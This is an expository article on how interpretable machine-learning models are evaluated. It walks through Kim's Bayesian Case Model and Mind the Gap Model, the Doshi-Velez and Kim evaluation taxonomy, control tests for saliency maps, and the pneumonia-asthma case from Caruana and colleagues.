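# Testing whether an interpretable model is interpretable: inspection, accuracy and human understanding

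## The three questions asked of an interpretable model

In machine learning, a model is interpretable if people can understand what it has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Researchers have designed many kinds of model to be interpretable, including short lists of rules, small decision trees, and models that describe data through typical examples. Showing that such a model is interpretable is considerably harder than calling it interpretable.

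A program can sort recipes into groups using only their ingredients, with no note of whether a dish is Mexican, French or a dessert. If it returns three groups, a cook will want to know what each one is, and a label like "group A" doesn't help. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of tutorial slides by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), shows how one such program, the Bayesian Case Model, explains its groups. It displays one recipe for each group and marks the ingredients that matter. Group A's recipe is a taco, with salsa, sour cream and avocado marked, but not the salt, pepper, oil, lettuce or taco shell. Group B's is a basic crepe, with flour and egg marked, and group C's is a chocolate berry tart, with chocolate and strawberry marked.

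Clustering means sorting items in this way, without a list of correct groups to learn from. In classification, people have already labelled some of the recipes, and the program learns from these to predict the label of a new one. An item's features are the properties that describe it, which here are the ingredients. A prototype is an example that stands for a whole group, as the taco does, and in the Bayesian Case Model it is always a real item from the data. Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah, who introduced the model in 2014, call the marked ingredients a subspace, meaning the set of features that are important in one cluster.

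The reason for using examples comes from psychology. Kim (2015), in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, cites field studies of experienced fire officers, who match a new fire to a typical case they know and do what usually works in such cases. If people reason this way, a program that shows them typical cases should suit them better than one that shows them tables of numbers.

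Kim compared her model with the usual alternative, a topic model, which describes each item as a mixture of topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over words or, for recipes, over ingredients. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It might describe the taco as mostly one topic, in which avocado and salsa are probable, and partly another, in which flour and butter are. The cook then sees ranked ingredients and has to guess the dish.

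### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The Bayesian Case Model is interpretable in a strict sense because the prototypes and subspaces that a person reads are parts of the model, which uses them to form clusters. Kim's thesis lists three familiar families of such models: linear models with few features, decision trees and decision lists, and models based on prototypes or cases.

In post-hoc explanation, a separate method explains an existing model that was not built to be readable, such as a large neural network. Some of these methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the original. Others produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most for the prediction. Kim and Doshi-Velez's slides warn that the imitation may differ from the original and that the map may not be true to the model. Slides from the University of Cambridge's lecture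 course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) add that a poor explanation can double the sources of error, since both the model and the explanation may be wrong, and that post-hoc methods often disagree with one another.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. An interpretable model starts with an advantage in faithfulness, but researchers still have to show that its parts make sense to people and that it does its job.

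### Kim's questions

In a talk in November 2015, Kim asked three questions about the Bayesian Case Model. Do the learned prototypes and subspaces make sense? Does learning them reduce the model's performance? Do they help people understand the results?

Her thesis of that summer uses different evidence for each of the three questions. It prints what the model learned from a recipe collection so that readers can judge whether it makes sense. The prototypes include pasta with herbs and tomato, a generic chili, microwave brownies and a spiced punch. The thesis assesses performance by comparing the model's prediction accuracy with that of earlier methods on standard datasets. It assesses understanding through an experiment in which people did significantly better at a task about clusters when they worked from the model's explanations. An anonymous reviewer of the original paper, in a report that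 NeurIPS has published, likewise described the experiments as testing whether the model preserved accuracy and improved interpretability for people.

*Mind the Gap* (Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez, 2015) also used the same three kinds of evidence, to support a method for picking out the features that best distinguish groups in a dataset. It showed the features the method extracted from data on animals, recipes and diseases, reported that performance matched or exceeded that of related methods, and included a user study with domain experts.

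All three questions are necessary because a bad model can still do well on any one of them.

A sensible-looking prototype persuades readers largely because they already know what chili is, and they may read the same kind of sense into a picture that has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses neither a trained model nor training data. The two looked very similar, so anyone judging by eye could have accepted the edge detector's output as an explanation of the classifier.

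This mistake is less likely with the Bayesian Case Model, because the prototype is part of the model. But a faithful prototype can still give a partial view of its cluster. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), Kim, Koyejo and Khanna argued that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that people also need to see the items that the prototypes represent badly. The tutorial slides list related limits of example-based models: a cluster may have no good representative, and people may overgeneralize from the one they get. For example, a cook who sees the taco may conclude that everything in group A comes in a shell.

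A model can be highly accurate without anyone being able to follow it. Sometimes that is acceptable. Doshi-Velez and Kim name ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. They argue that explanation becomes necessary when the people who set the problem could not specify everything they wanted. A lender may want a fair classifier without being able to define fairness in full, and a scientist who wants new knowledge cannot specify it in advance. In such cases, a high score on the specified part of the goal is weak evidence about the rest.

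An accurate model may also be hard to read even if it belongs to a readable family. Kim's tutorial illustrated this with decision trees, the textbook example of an interpretable model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The audience was meant to follow trees about animals, conferences and the weather, and to clap, stomp or raise a hand according to the answer they reached. The first tree had three questions. A later one had about twenty, and the audience was then meant to work out its overall logic and which feature mattered most. The slides also note that a tree may need many splits to fit a complicated function, so a researcher who tries to make a tree more accurate may lose the readability that was the reason for choosing it.

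For clustering, it is also not obvious what accuracy means. Kim's thesis gives the example of a shop that wants to group its customers to match them with sales staff. Grouping by type of purchase and grouping by region might score equally well on the model's internal measure, yet the regional grouping might be far more useful because it fits how the company already organises its teams. There is no list of correct answers for choosing between them. A researcher can reasonably check the clusters against labels from elsewhere, but the result then depends on whether those labels describe the grouping the user wanted.

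The question about people's understanding comes closest to what most of us mean by interpretability, but it can also mislead. Kim and Doshi-Velez retell a well-known medical case in their slides. A health-care project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The rule is easy to understand but dangerous as a guide to treatment. Doctors regarded asthmatic patients as high-risk and treated them aggressively, which probably explains their lower risk in the data. A hospital that relied on the rule to send these patients home would take away the care that had protected them.

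Someone who read the asthma rule could predict the model's output perfectly and would score full marks in an experiment on understanding. The rule's plainness also allowed doctors to see the problem, which might have gone unnoticed in an opaque model. According to the slides, interpretability is not the same as safety, though it can help expose safety issues.

### Two meanings of "sanity check"

Much of the later literature discusses these matters under the name "sanity check", and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

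The everyday meaning corresponds to Kim's question about sense. A researcher looks at the learned prototypes and features and judges whether they are plausible. For brownies, chocolate should be among the important ingredients, and if salt is the marked feature instead, something has gone wrong. This check is called inspection here.

The other meaning comes from work by Adebayo and colleagues, including Kim. Their sanity check, called a control test here, is an experiment on the explanation method. The researcher changes something the explanation should depend on and sees whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, which removed any real relation between image and label, and trained the network again. A map that looks much the same after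 either change cannot be showing what the network had learned. Some widely used methods failed in this way.

This is now the common technical sense. Kim (2021) used it in a keynote on saliency maps, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-randomizing procedure to a new image classifier under the heading "Sanity Check". In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) examined how two prototype-based classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, display their prototypes, and found the displays faulty. A model may therefore compute with prototypes but display them to people incorrectly.

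Inspection and control tests can disagree in both directions, because inspection compares an explanation with what people already believe, while a control test compares it with the model or the data. The edge detector's drawing looks fine on inspection but would fail any control test, since it doesn't depend on the network. The asthma rule looks wrong to a doctor but would very probably pass, since a model trained on shuffled outcomes would be unlikely to contain it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the weight-randomizing control test. It reports that the test's results depend on the data, and that a method which had failed the original version passed on tasks designed to remove this effect.

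### Three kinds of evaluation

In February 2017, Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a more general scheme for judging tests of interpretability, which sorts them by who takes part and what they do. They complained that the field relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it". Kim concedes in her tutorial slides that she had made such claims in her own work.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task or something close to it. If a model is for doctors who diagnose a particular disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors or discover new facts. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations written by people, a demanding baseline. This kind of evaluation provides the strongest evidence available, but it is the slowest and most expensive, and its results are hard to compare across studies.

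*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. In forward simulation, the participant has to match the model whether or not the model is right, which is why the asthma rule would do so well.

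*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for interpretability, such as the number of features a model uses. This takes few resources and allows exact comparison, but the property may not matter to anyone. An example from the slides is whether a model with five features would save more patients than a model with ten.

Kim's question about understanding fits this scheme. Her experiment with the Bayesian Case Model was human-grounded, and a study in which specialists used a model in their own work would be application-grounded.

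Doshi-Velez and Kim count better predictive performance as functionally grounded evidence of interpretability only if human experiments have already shown that type of model to be interpretable. Accuracy figures for a new prototype model therefore add to the case for its interpretability only if somebody has first established that people understand prototypes.

Inspection is harder still to place. The tutorial slides seem to put the question "Does it look reasonable?" at the functional end of the range, next to counts of features, where cost and validity are both low. A person does the inspecting, but when that person is the researcher who built the model and chose which clusters to print, there is no experiment and no result that could have come out differently. The same judgement becomes human-grounded evidence once outsiders make it under controlled conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe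 asking people to choose between two explanations as a quantitative version of this basic plausibility test.

They advise researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. Lay participants and a simplified task are enough to test the claim that people grasp clusters more easily from a prototype than from a topic, but testing the claim that the recipe program will be useful in a kitchen requires cooks.

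## Models that learn prototypes and important features

The Bayesian Case Model is a generative model, which means it describes how a series of random steps could have produced a dataset. A program then works backwards from the real data to the clusters, prototypes and subspaces that probably produced them. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2014) explain the idea with films in *Latent Case Model*, a technical report that describes the model under an earlier name. Someone who likes the same horror films as you is a useful guide to that genre, whatever they think of cartoons. The model therefore builds each item from the important pieces of prototypes, so a viewer's profile might combine the horror films of one typical viewer with the action films of another.

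### How the model generates an item

The data consist of N items described by the same features, such as colour or shape, and each feature has a limited number of possible values. The researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance, although an extended version of the model could learn it.

For each cluster, the model picks one of the N items uniformly at random as the prototype. It then turns each feature on with probability q, which the researcher sets. The features that are on make up the cluster's subspace.

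The cluster also needs a probability for every possible value of every feature. These depend on a weight function g. For a value v of a given feature,

- g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is on and v is the prototype's value;
- g(v) = λ in every other case.

Here λ and c are positive constants. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random probabilities that add up to one. On average, a value's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

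Kim uses λ = 1 and c = 50 in her thesis. With these settings, suppose the items are cartoon faces that can be green, orange or blue, and the cluster's prototype is green. If colour is on, green has weight 51 and the other two colours have weight 1 each. The expected probability of green is then 51/53, or about 96%, and orange and blue get about 2% each. If colour is off, the prototype's colour makes no difference, so all three weights are 1 and each colour has an expected probability of 1/3.

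If an important feature has V possible values, the expected probability of the prototype's value is (1 + c)/(V + c). The constant λ cancels out, so the expected probability is 96% with both the thesis's λ = 1 and the 2014 report's λ = 2. The value of λ does affect how far a particular draw strays from the average. If λ = 1 and the model hasn't marked colour as important, every way of dividing the probability among the three colours is equally likely. The most probable colour then gets about 61% on average, so a cluster can still lean towards one colour.

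Once the clusters are defined, the model generates an item by first drawing its mixture weights, which set how much of the item should come from each cluster. Another constant, α, controls these weights, and when it is small, almost all the weight usually falls on a single cluster. For each feature, the model then picks a cluster according to the mixture weights and draws a value from that cluster's probabilities.

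Suppose a cluster's prototype is a green square face, and only colour and shape are marked as important, with three possible values for each. Among faces that take all their features from this cluster, about 93% will be both green and square. Their eyes and mouths have no built-in tendency to match the prototype's. With a larger α, the model would more often produce a face that takes its colour from this cluster and its eyes from another.

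In the model as described so far, a value matches the prototype's only if the two are identical, which would be too strict for measurements such as age. Kim and colleagues suggest instead treating two numbers as a match if they are close enough.

In the Bayesian Case Model, a single prototype supplies each feature, and every member of a cluster shares the same list of important features. *Bayesian Patchworks* (Moghaddass and Rudin, 2018) removes both restrictions in a related model for medical diagnosis that learns from labelled cases. The model selects a separate set of past patients for each new patient and decides which features of each past patient are relevant. The past patients then vote on the new patient's features and diagnosis. Someone with a heart condition and a sports injury can resemble one past patient in the heart and another in the injury. The explanation fits the individual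 more closely, but it no longer describes a group. Moghaddass and Rudin say that their model may not be the right one for policy decisions about subpopulations. The Bayesian Case Model's shared prototype has an advantage there.

### Working backwards with Gibbs sampling

In practice the researcher has only the items, so the program has to infer the cluster labels, the prototypes and the on-off switches. Kim and colleagues use Gibbs sampling for this. The program starts from a guess, often a random one, and redraws each unknown in turn from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. After many rounds, the draws come mostly from combinations that explain the data well. In her thesis, Kim ran 1,000 rounds on the standard datasets. The program doesn't have to redraw the mixture weights or the value probabilities, because the formulas average over all their possible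 values.

The program redraws the cluster label for one feature of one item at a time, such as the colour of the seventh face. It is likely to choose a cluster that already supplies many of that face's other features. It is also likely to choose a cluster in which the face's colour is common, or one in which colour is switched on and the prototype has the same colour as the face.

For a switch, the program compares how well the two settings account for the values currently in the cluster. Suppose that ten faces take their colour from the cluster, that the prototype is green, and that q is 0.5, so that neither setting has a head start. With λ = 1 and c = 50 as before, the formula gives these odds:

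| Colours of the ten faces | Odds that colour is important |
|---|---|
| 10 green | about 46 to 1 in favour |
| 8 green, 1 orange, 1 blue | about 1.2 to 1 in favour |
| 4 green, 3 orange, 3 blue | about 5,000 to 1 against |

The clear cases hardly depend on q, but the borderline one does. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8, the value Kim used for handwritten digits, multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability that colour is important in the middle row from 54% to 82%. The researcher's choice of q therefore partly determines the number of features in a subspace, and a reader who sees a short list of ingredients should ask how q was set.

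When the program redraws a prototype, it uses only the features that are switched on. An item is a likely prototype if it has the cluster's common values on those features, even if its other features are quite unusual. If several items do equally well, the program picks one arbitrarily. In the recipe example, the cook may therefore learn very little about the rest of group A from the taco's unmarked ingredients.

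The sampler may also move between several good solutions. A NeurIPS reviewer of *The Bayesian Case Model* asked why accuracy on a dataset of newsgroup posts jumped about from round to round, and took this for poor convergence. Kim and her co-authors replied that the data probably allowed several good solutions and that a properly working sampler visits all of them. If they are right, two researchers who print the prototypes after different rounds may get different explanations even if neither made a mistake.

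### The same clusters in a topic model

LDA also builds each item from a mixture, but it has no prototypes or feature switches, so it describes a topic by listing values with their probabilities.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with 240 cartoon faces that vary in colour, shape, eyes and mouth. The faces form three clusters, and two features matter in each.

| Cluster | LDA: probabilities of the top three feature values | Bayesian Case Model |
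|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26, 0.23, 0.12 | one green square face; colour and shape important |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.16 | one orange face; colour and eyes important |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.15 | one face; eyes and mouth important |

In every cluster, the top two entries in LDA's list are the values of the features that the Bayesian Case Model marks as important. But LDA sets no cutoff, so the reader has to decide how many entries are important. The drop after the second entry is a clue. The reader must also assemble a face from separate parts, whereas the Bayesian Case Model shows a whole one.

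LDA treats the values within a topic as independent, so it could easily combine eyes and a nose that would overlap on a real face. In the Bayesian Case Model, the important values of a cluster all come from one real item, the prototype, so we know they can occur together. But the model still draws each feature of a new face separately, and Kim acknowledges that it could also produce the impossible face, though less often.

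The faces demonstrate two kinds of output but can't show which is better. Kim and colleagues generated them from the Bayesian Case Model itself, so the data met its assumptions exactly. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the important features were identical to LDA's top features, and complained that the paper didn't explain why people should find the prototypes easier to interpret. Another noted that researchers often get a representative example from LDA too, by taking the item with the highest probability under each topic.

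### Why learning both together can cost little

An example picked from a finished LDA model is a post-hoc explanation. The topics are already fixed, so if one has no good representative, the researcher has to show a poor one. The Bayesian Case Model learns its clusters, prototypes and subspaces together, so whether a good prototype is available affects which clusters it forms.

Two clusters might each contain ten recipes, described by ten features with three possible values each. In both clusters, every feature has a common value that nine recipes share. In the first cluster, the same nine recipes have the common value for every feature, and the tenth differs in all of them. In the second, each recipe differs from the common pattern in one feature, which is different for each recipe. A mixture model that only counts how often each value occurs will score the two clusters equally. The Bayesian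 Case Model will score the first higher because only that cluster contains a recipe with all ten common values. With λ = 1, c = 50 and q = 0.5, the best prototype and subspace for the first cluster are nearly eight times as probable as the best ones for the second.

There are often many ways to cluster a dataset that fit about equally well, and the preference for good prototypes helps to choose among them. The model can therefore provide an explanation without losing much accuracy.

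The switches limit the damage when no item is a good prototype for a cluster. The model can turn features off, and with every feature off it becomes an ordinary mixture model for that cluster. Turning a feature off multiplies the probability of the solution by 1 − q instead of q, but this penalty doesn't grow with the number of items, so in a large dataset the evidence will outweigh it. The explanation is then less informative, because it is only a prototype with no features marked as important.

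Kim also makes the stronger suggestion that prototypes can improve accuracy, because a real example shows which values go together, and LDA has no equivalent. This is plausible where the data cluster around typical cases. Otherwise, setting c = 50, which amounts to adding fifty imaginary copies of the prototype's value, could make the model less accurate, particularly if there are few items.

One reviewer saw no reason to expect a clustering model to be both accurate and easy to interpret on learning problems in general, and thought this expectation contradicted the usual understanding in machine learning. The reviewer preferred methods that keep only a few features and have an explicit setting to trade accuracy for simplicity. Kim and her co-authors objected, in a reply that NeurIPS published with the reviews, that such methods are linear, while theirs can capture more complicated patterns,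 and that a shorter list of features isn't always easier to understand.

Neither side could settle this by argument. The tie-breaking account shows that the loss of fit can be small, but this depends on whether the dataset has several groupings that fit almost equally well, including some with good prototypes. The account also concerns only fit to the data, and groupings that fit equally well may not be equally useful, as with the shop's customers. The preference for good prototypes doesn't always help to choose between them. If a dataset contains equal numbers of red circles, yellow circles, red triangles and yellow triangles, a split by colour and a split by shape have equally good prototypes.

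### Characterizing a cluster and distinguishing it from others

The Bayesian Case Model marks a feature as important to a cluster based only on the feature's values inside that cluster. If nearly every chili and nearly every pasta dish contains salt, the model can mark salt as important in both clusters. Salt is then a correct part of each cluster's description, but it doesn't help a cook tell them apart. A doctor choosing between two diseases has the same problem if both cause fever.

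A feature *characterizes* a cluster if it is typical of the cluster's members, and *distinguishes* the cluster if it is more or less common there than elsewhere. In *Mind the Gap*, Kim and colleagues argue that the usual summaries, including lists of the most probable words and the prototypes and subspaces of the Bayesian Case Model, only characterize clusters. Their alternative, the Mind the Gap Model, replaces prototypes with a list of features, or small groups of features, that distinguish some clusters from others.

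The model works with data in which each feature is either present or absent. It sorts the features into groups, gives each group an "and" or "or" rule, and classifies each group as important or unimportant. Each group has a probability of being present in each cluster. For an important group, the model draws each cluster's probability either from a distribution of high values or from one of low values. For an unimportant group, it draws all of them from a single distribution with one peak.

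To generate an item, the model assigns it to exactly one cluster, whereas the Bayesian Case Model allows a mixture. It then samples whether each feature group is present, using that cluster's probability for the group. If a group is absent, the item has none of the group's features. If an "and" group is present, the item has all of the group's features, and if an "or" group is present, it has at least one.

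The gap in the Mind the Gap Model is the space between high and low probabilities. Suppose one group of features has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in four clusters, and another has 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The first group divides the clusters cleanly in two, but the second leaves a reader unsure where the middle two belong. The model is designed to select the first group and not the second. An earlier model by Guan, Dy and Jordan, which Kim and colleagues use as their main comparison, would count both groups as important, because it treats features as unimportant only if their probabilities are the same in every cluster. Kim and colleagues chose to look for gaps after talking with specialists in several fields, who often cared more about clear separation than about variation. That is a reasonable basis for a design, but informal conversations are weak evidence that people in general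 find gaps easier to understand.

This illustration also uses cartoon faces, 400 of them with eight features. Vacation faces tend to have hats and sunglasses, winter faces have earmuffs and scarves, and student faces have silly glasses and pencils. The model's output was "hat or sunglasses" for the vacation cluster and "earmuffs or scarf or smile" for the winter cluster. For the student cluster, it was silly glasses and pencils, apparently as two separate entries. Face colour, which is unrelated to the clusters, did not appear in the output.

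Either the hat or the sunglasses would have been enough to identify the vacation cluster, so a method that looks for the smallest useful set of features would have dropped one of them. Many feature selection methods do this on purpose, because it reduces the number of measurements needed to sort future items. Kim and colleagues wanted a complete list, because a researcher exploring data may learn something from the feature that a shorter list would omit, and grouping the features keeps the complete list readable.

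The program fits the model by alternating between two tasks. It starts with each feature in its own group and tries merging groups, keeping the mergers that most improve a single overall score. It then holds the groups fixed and updates the clusters and the decisions about which groups are important. One reviewer objected that analysts had long grouped features before selecting among them. Kim and colleagues replied that an existing commercial procedure combines features into weighted sums, which are harder to read than "and" and "or", and that their own model uses a single score for both grouping and selection. The argument for joint learning therefore also applies to this model, which uses gaps instead of prototypes.

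The simple rules limit what the model can express. An "and" group requires its features to appear together every time, so a single student with a pencil but no silly glasses rules out "silly glasses and pencil". An "or" group is easier to satisfy but less informative, since "hat or sunglasses" doesn't show which of the two is more common. Kim and colleagues also restricted each feature to one group to keep the computation manageable. If salt went with pepper in one kind of dish and with caramel in another, the model could report only one of the two pairings.

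## Inspecting what the model has learned

To inspect a clustering model, a researcher prints each cluster's explanation beside some of its members and judges whether the explanation fits. The Bayesian Case Model might represent a cluster of stews with an unusual prototype, such as a cold soup, or mark features unrelated to what the members share. It might also give two clusters the same explanation, or put chili and brownies in one cluster. It helps to list such failures before looking at the output, because most people can find a reason for almost any result once they have seen it.

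### Digits and chili

Kim, Rudin and Shah inspected the model's output on two datasets in their 2014 NeurIPS paper. One contains images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, so each image has 256 features. The prototype of a cluster is a real image of a digit, such as a seven, and its subspace is a set of pixels.

After many rounds of sampling, the subspaces consisted of the pixels that define the prototype's digit, including pixels with no ink. Kim and her co-authors point out that an empty area on the left helps to define a seven, because a nine would have its loop there. The subspaces excluded pixels that varied between digits in the same cluster.

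This result is sensible, and a display of ink alone would not have shown it. But the person looking makes the comparison with the nine. The model uses only the values inside the cluster, so it could mark the same empty area even if the dataset contained no nines. It can also mark the edges of the image, which are blank in nearly every digit.

The subspaces also changed during sampling. The program started from random clusters, each a mixture of digits. The digits in each cluster had little in common except their blank edges, so the subspaces changed there first. In later rounds the model learned to separate threes from fives, which have ink in many of the same places. This sequence is better evidence than the final images alone, because it matches how the model should behave. A subspace that looked like a clear seven in the first round, when its cluster was still a mixture of digits, would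 have been suspicious.

The other dataset contains recipes. For one cluster, the model chose "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and marked beer, chili powder and tomato. Only beer is surprising, and the researchers test the result only by commenting that beer is a typical ingredient of chili. They would presumably have said the same about beans or cumin, so it is hard to think of a likely result that would have counted as a failure. Counting how many recipes inside and outside the cluster contain beer would have been more informative.

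### Animals and recipes

The Mind the Gap Model outputs a grid. Each row is a feature or group of features that the model identifies as important, each column is a cluster, and a light box means that the feature is likely to be present in that cluster. Kim and colleagues printed such grids for animals, recipes and patients with autism.

The animal data describe 101 animals by 21 properties. In the grid, the mammals don't lay eggs, the insects have no teeth or backbone and are rarely predators, and many of the water animals don't breathe air. Anyone can check these facts, and a biology teacher would mention differences like these.

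Read literally, one of the groupings that Kim and colleagues give as natural, "backbone or tail or toothless", barely distinguishes between animals, since mammals qualify by having a backbone and insects by having no teeth. "Toothless" may be a slip for "toothed", because the original property is "has teeth". In either case, the three words look plausible at a glance, so a reader will find the problem only by applying the rule to particular animals.

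The recipe data contain 56 recipes with 147 ingredients in total, which the model reduced to three important features. Kim and colleagues describe these features roughly as follows.

| Feature | Pasta | Chili | Brownies | Punch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several spices | present | present | present | absent |
| Basic seasonings such as salt and pepper | present | present | present | absent |
| Savoury ingredients such as oil, garlic and shallots | common | common | uncommon | uncommon |

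Each row makes sense by itself, but the columns for pasta and chili are identical, so a cook could not use this description to tell them apart, although the model's purpose is to find what distinguishes clusters. The first two rows also divide the dishes in the same way. The shades in the grid may show finer differences between pasta and chili, but the model is meant to find clear gaps. The Bayesian Case Model's chili powder and beer would probably be more useful here.

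Kim and colleagues also mention a group "salt or pepper or cream", apparently the same group they describe elsewhere as basic spices. Cream isn't a spice, so describing the group that way makes it look more coherent than it was.

### Standards of comparison

In these examples, the standard is what the researchers and their readers already know about food and animals. This common sense is the weakest standard because it rules out very little in advance and the person applying it usually wants the model to succeed.

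Known labels provide a stronger check because someone else chose them beforehand. Kim and colleagues named each recipe cluster after the label that most of its recipes had, so a cluster that mixed punch with brownies would have been easy to spot. For images of digits and faces, they calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's cluster helps predict its label. But labels can only be used to check the clusters. Knowing that a recipe is labeled "chili" doesn't settle whether beer should be an important feature. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that individual pixels in their image data have little meaning on their own.

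Planted structure allows an even stricter test, because a researcher who generates the data knows which features belong to each cluster and so can check the explanation too. In the 400 cartoon faces, for example, the model's group of features for the winter cluster included a smile along with the earmuffs and scarf. A reader relying on common sense would accept this, but the smile is not among the features that Kim and colleagues gave as typical of winter faces, so it needs explaining, perhaps by a coincidence in the sample. The weakness of planted structure is that researchers tend to plant the kind their model can find, as with the 240 faces generated from the Bayesian Case Model itself.

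For real data, the strongest standard is a finding that others have published from different data. Kim and colleagues seemed to have one for autism. They selected 184 patients with at least 200 recorded diagnoses each, and their model reduced 58 common diagnoses to nine groups. Several groups resembled clusters reported in *Comorbidity Clusters in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Doshi-Velez, Ge and Kohane, 2014), which studied 4,927 patients at a Boston hospital. One of those clusters featured seizures, another psychiatric disorders, and a third problems in several parts of the body, including the ears and the gut. The three clusters together covered only about a tenth of the Boston patients, and the clustering method could not divide most of the others any further.

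The two studies aren't independent, however, because Doshi-Velez worked on both and Kim and colleagues used data from the earlier one. Their agreement suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on a single algorithm, but the pattern could still come from peculiarities in one hospital's records.

Later studies provide a better test. *Electronic Health Record Based Algorithm to Identify Patients with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, by Lingren, Chen and colleagues (2016), clustered 20,658 patients from three hospitals. It again found seizure and psychiatric clusters, along with one for developmental disorders, but no separate cluster for gut problems. This study still overlapped with the 2014 study, since it included the Boston hospital and Doshi-Velez was a co-author. *Clustering of Co-occurring Conditions in Autism Spectrum Disorder during Early Childhood*, by Vargason, Frye and colleagues, used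 medical claims and had no author in common with the 2014 study. Its three clusters were children with high rates of every diagnosis, children with mainly developmental delays, and children with low rates of every diagnosis.

The high-rate cluster resembles one in the Mind the Gap grid, a group of very sick patients in whom all nine features were likely. The lack of a psychiatric cluster is only weak evidence against the earlier finding, because most of the psychiatric diagnoses in the Boston records became gradually more common between the ages of 5 and 15, and these children were younger. The gut disorders have the least support as a separate cluster, although diagnoses can occur together without forming a distinct group of patients.

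### The referee's objection

NeurIPS published the referees' reports on the Mind the Gap Model in 2015, and one referee criticized the inspection results. The referee thought the paper's main claim was easier interpretation, and called the evidence for it "very weak" because the researchers had only described the features and argued that they were reasonable. The referee found the arguments sensible but wanted judgements from several outside people, recruited through a service such as Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The referee also complained that the paper didn't show what rival methods would have produced, although some already existed for describing the differences between clusters.

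In their reply, Kim and colleagues agreed that interpretability is hard to evaluate and that experiments with people are one way to do it. They promised to add feedback from the specialists who had supplied the disease data, and the published paper contains a small study with three experts. The specialists knew the subject far better than online workers would, but they were connected to the project. For comparison with rival methods, Kim and colleagues cited the mutual information scores, which compare clusters rather than explanations.

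The referee was right about the missing baseline. Almost any competent method would discover that punch contains no garlic. Without a second grid showing the baseline's results, readers can't tell whether the patterns in the first grid reflect the model's quality or are just obvious in the dataset.

### A harmful pattern that was true of the data

The pneumonia project shows how useful inspection can be. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which began in the mid-1990s and was meant to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the rule linking asthma with a lower risk of death came from a less accurate program whose rules people could read. The asthmatic patients had usually gone straight to intensive care, which accounts for their low death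 rate.

The researchers decided not to try the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers preferred logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. It had learned the same pattern, but they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

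Caruana and colleagues later trained a new kind of model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It calculates risk by adding up contributions from individual features and a few pairs of features, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before changing the model.

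The model had learned the asthma pattern correctly, even though the pattern looked wrong. Asthmatics in the data died less often, and a model that predicted the opposite would probably have been less accurate on new patients treated the same way. The pattern was dangerous because the model was intended to be used to decide whom to send home.

The same model had other odd features with different causes. Its predicted risk fell above the age of 100, where there were very few patients. Caruana and colleagues put this down to mild overfitting, in which a model fits chance variation in its data as if it were a real pattern. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no recorded rates in that range. Someone had apparently entered all normal rates as zero.

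An implausible feature is therefore a reason to investigate whether the fault lies in the learning, the data or the planned use. Counting deaths among asthmatics would confirm that the pattern is in the records. Training on a different sample helps to identify patterns that arose by chance in one dataset, and Caruana and colleagues suggest doing this for a puzzling jump in risk at about age 86. Neither check shows whether it is safe to act on a pattern, so the researcher also needs somebody who knows how the hospital treated its patients.

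Features that look plausible also need checking, because people rarely investigate a result they like. Inspection alone can't show whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Control tests with randomized models are meant to check this.

### Making inspection stricter

A researcher should show every cluster, and every feature in each explanation. Kim and colleagues listed only two diagnoses from each of the nine autism groups and gave a count of the rest, so readers couldn't check for diagnoses that didn't belong. Caruana and colleagues printed 28 of their model's 56 graphs, choosing some of the more interesting ones. Both papers had limited space, but an appendix could hold the rest.

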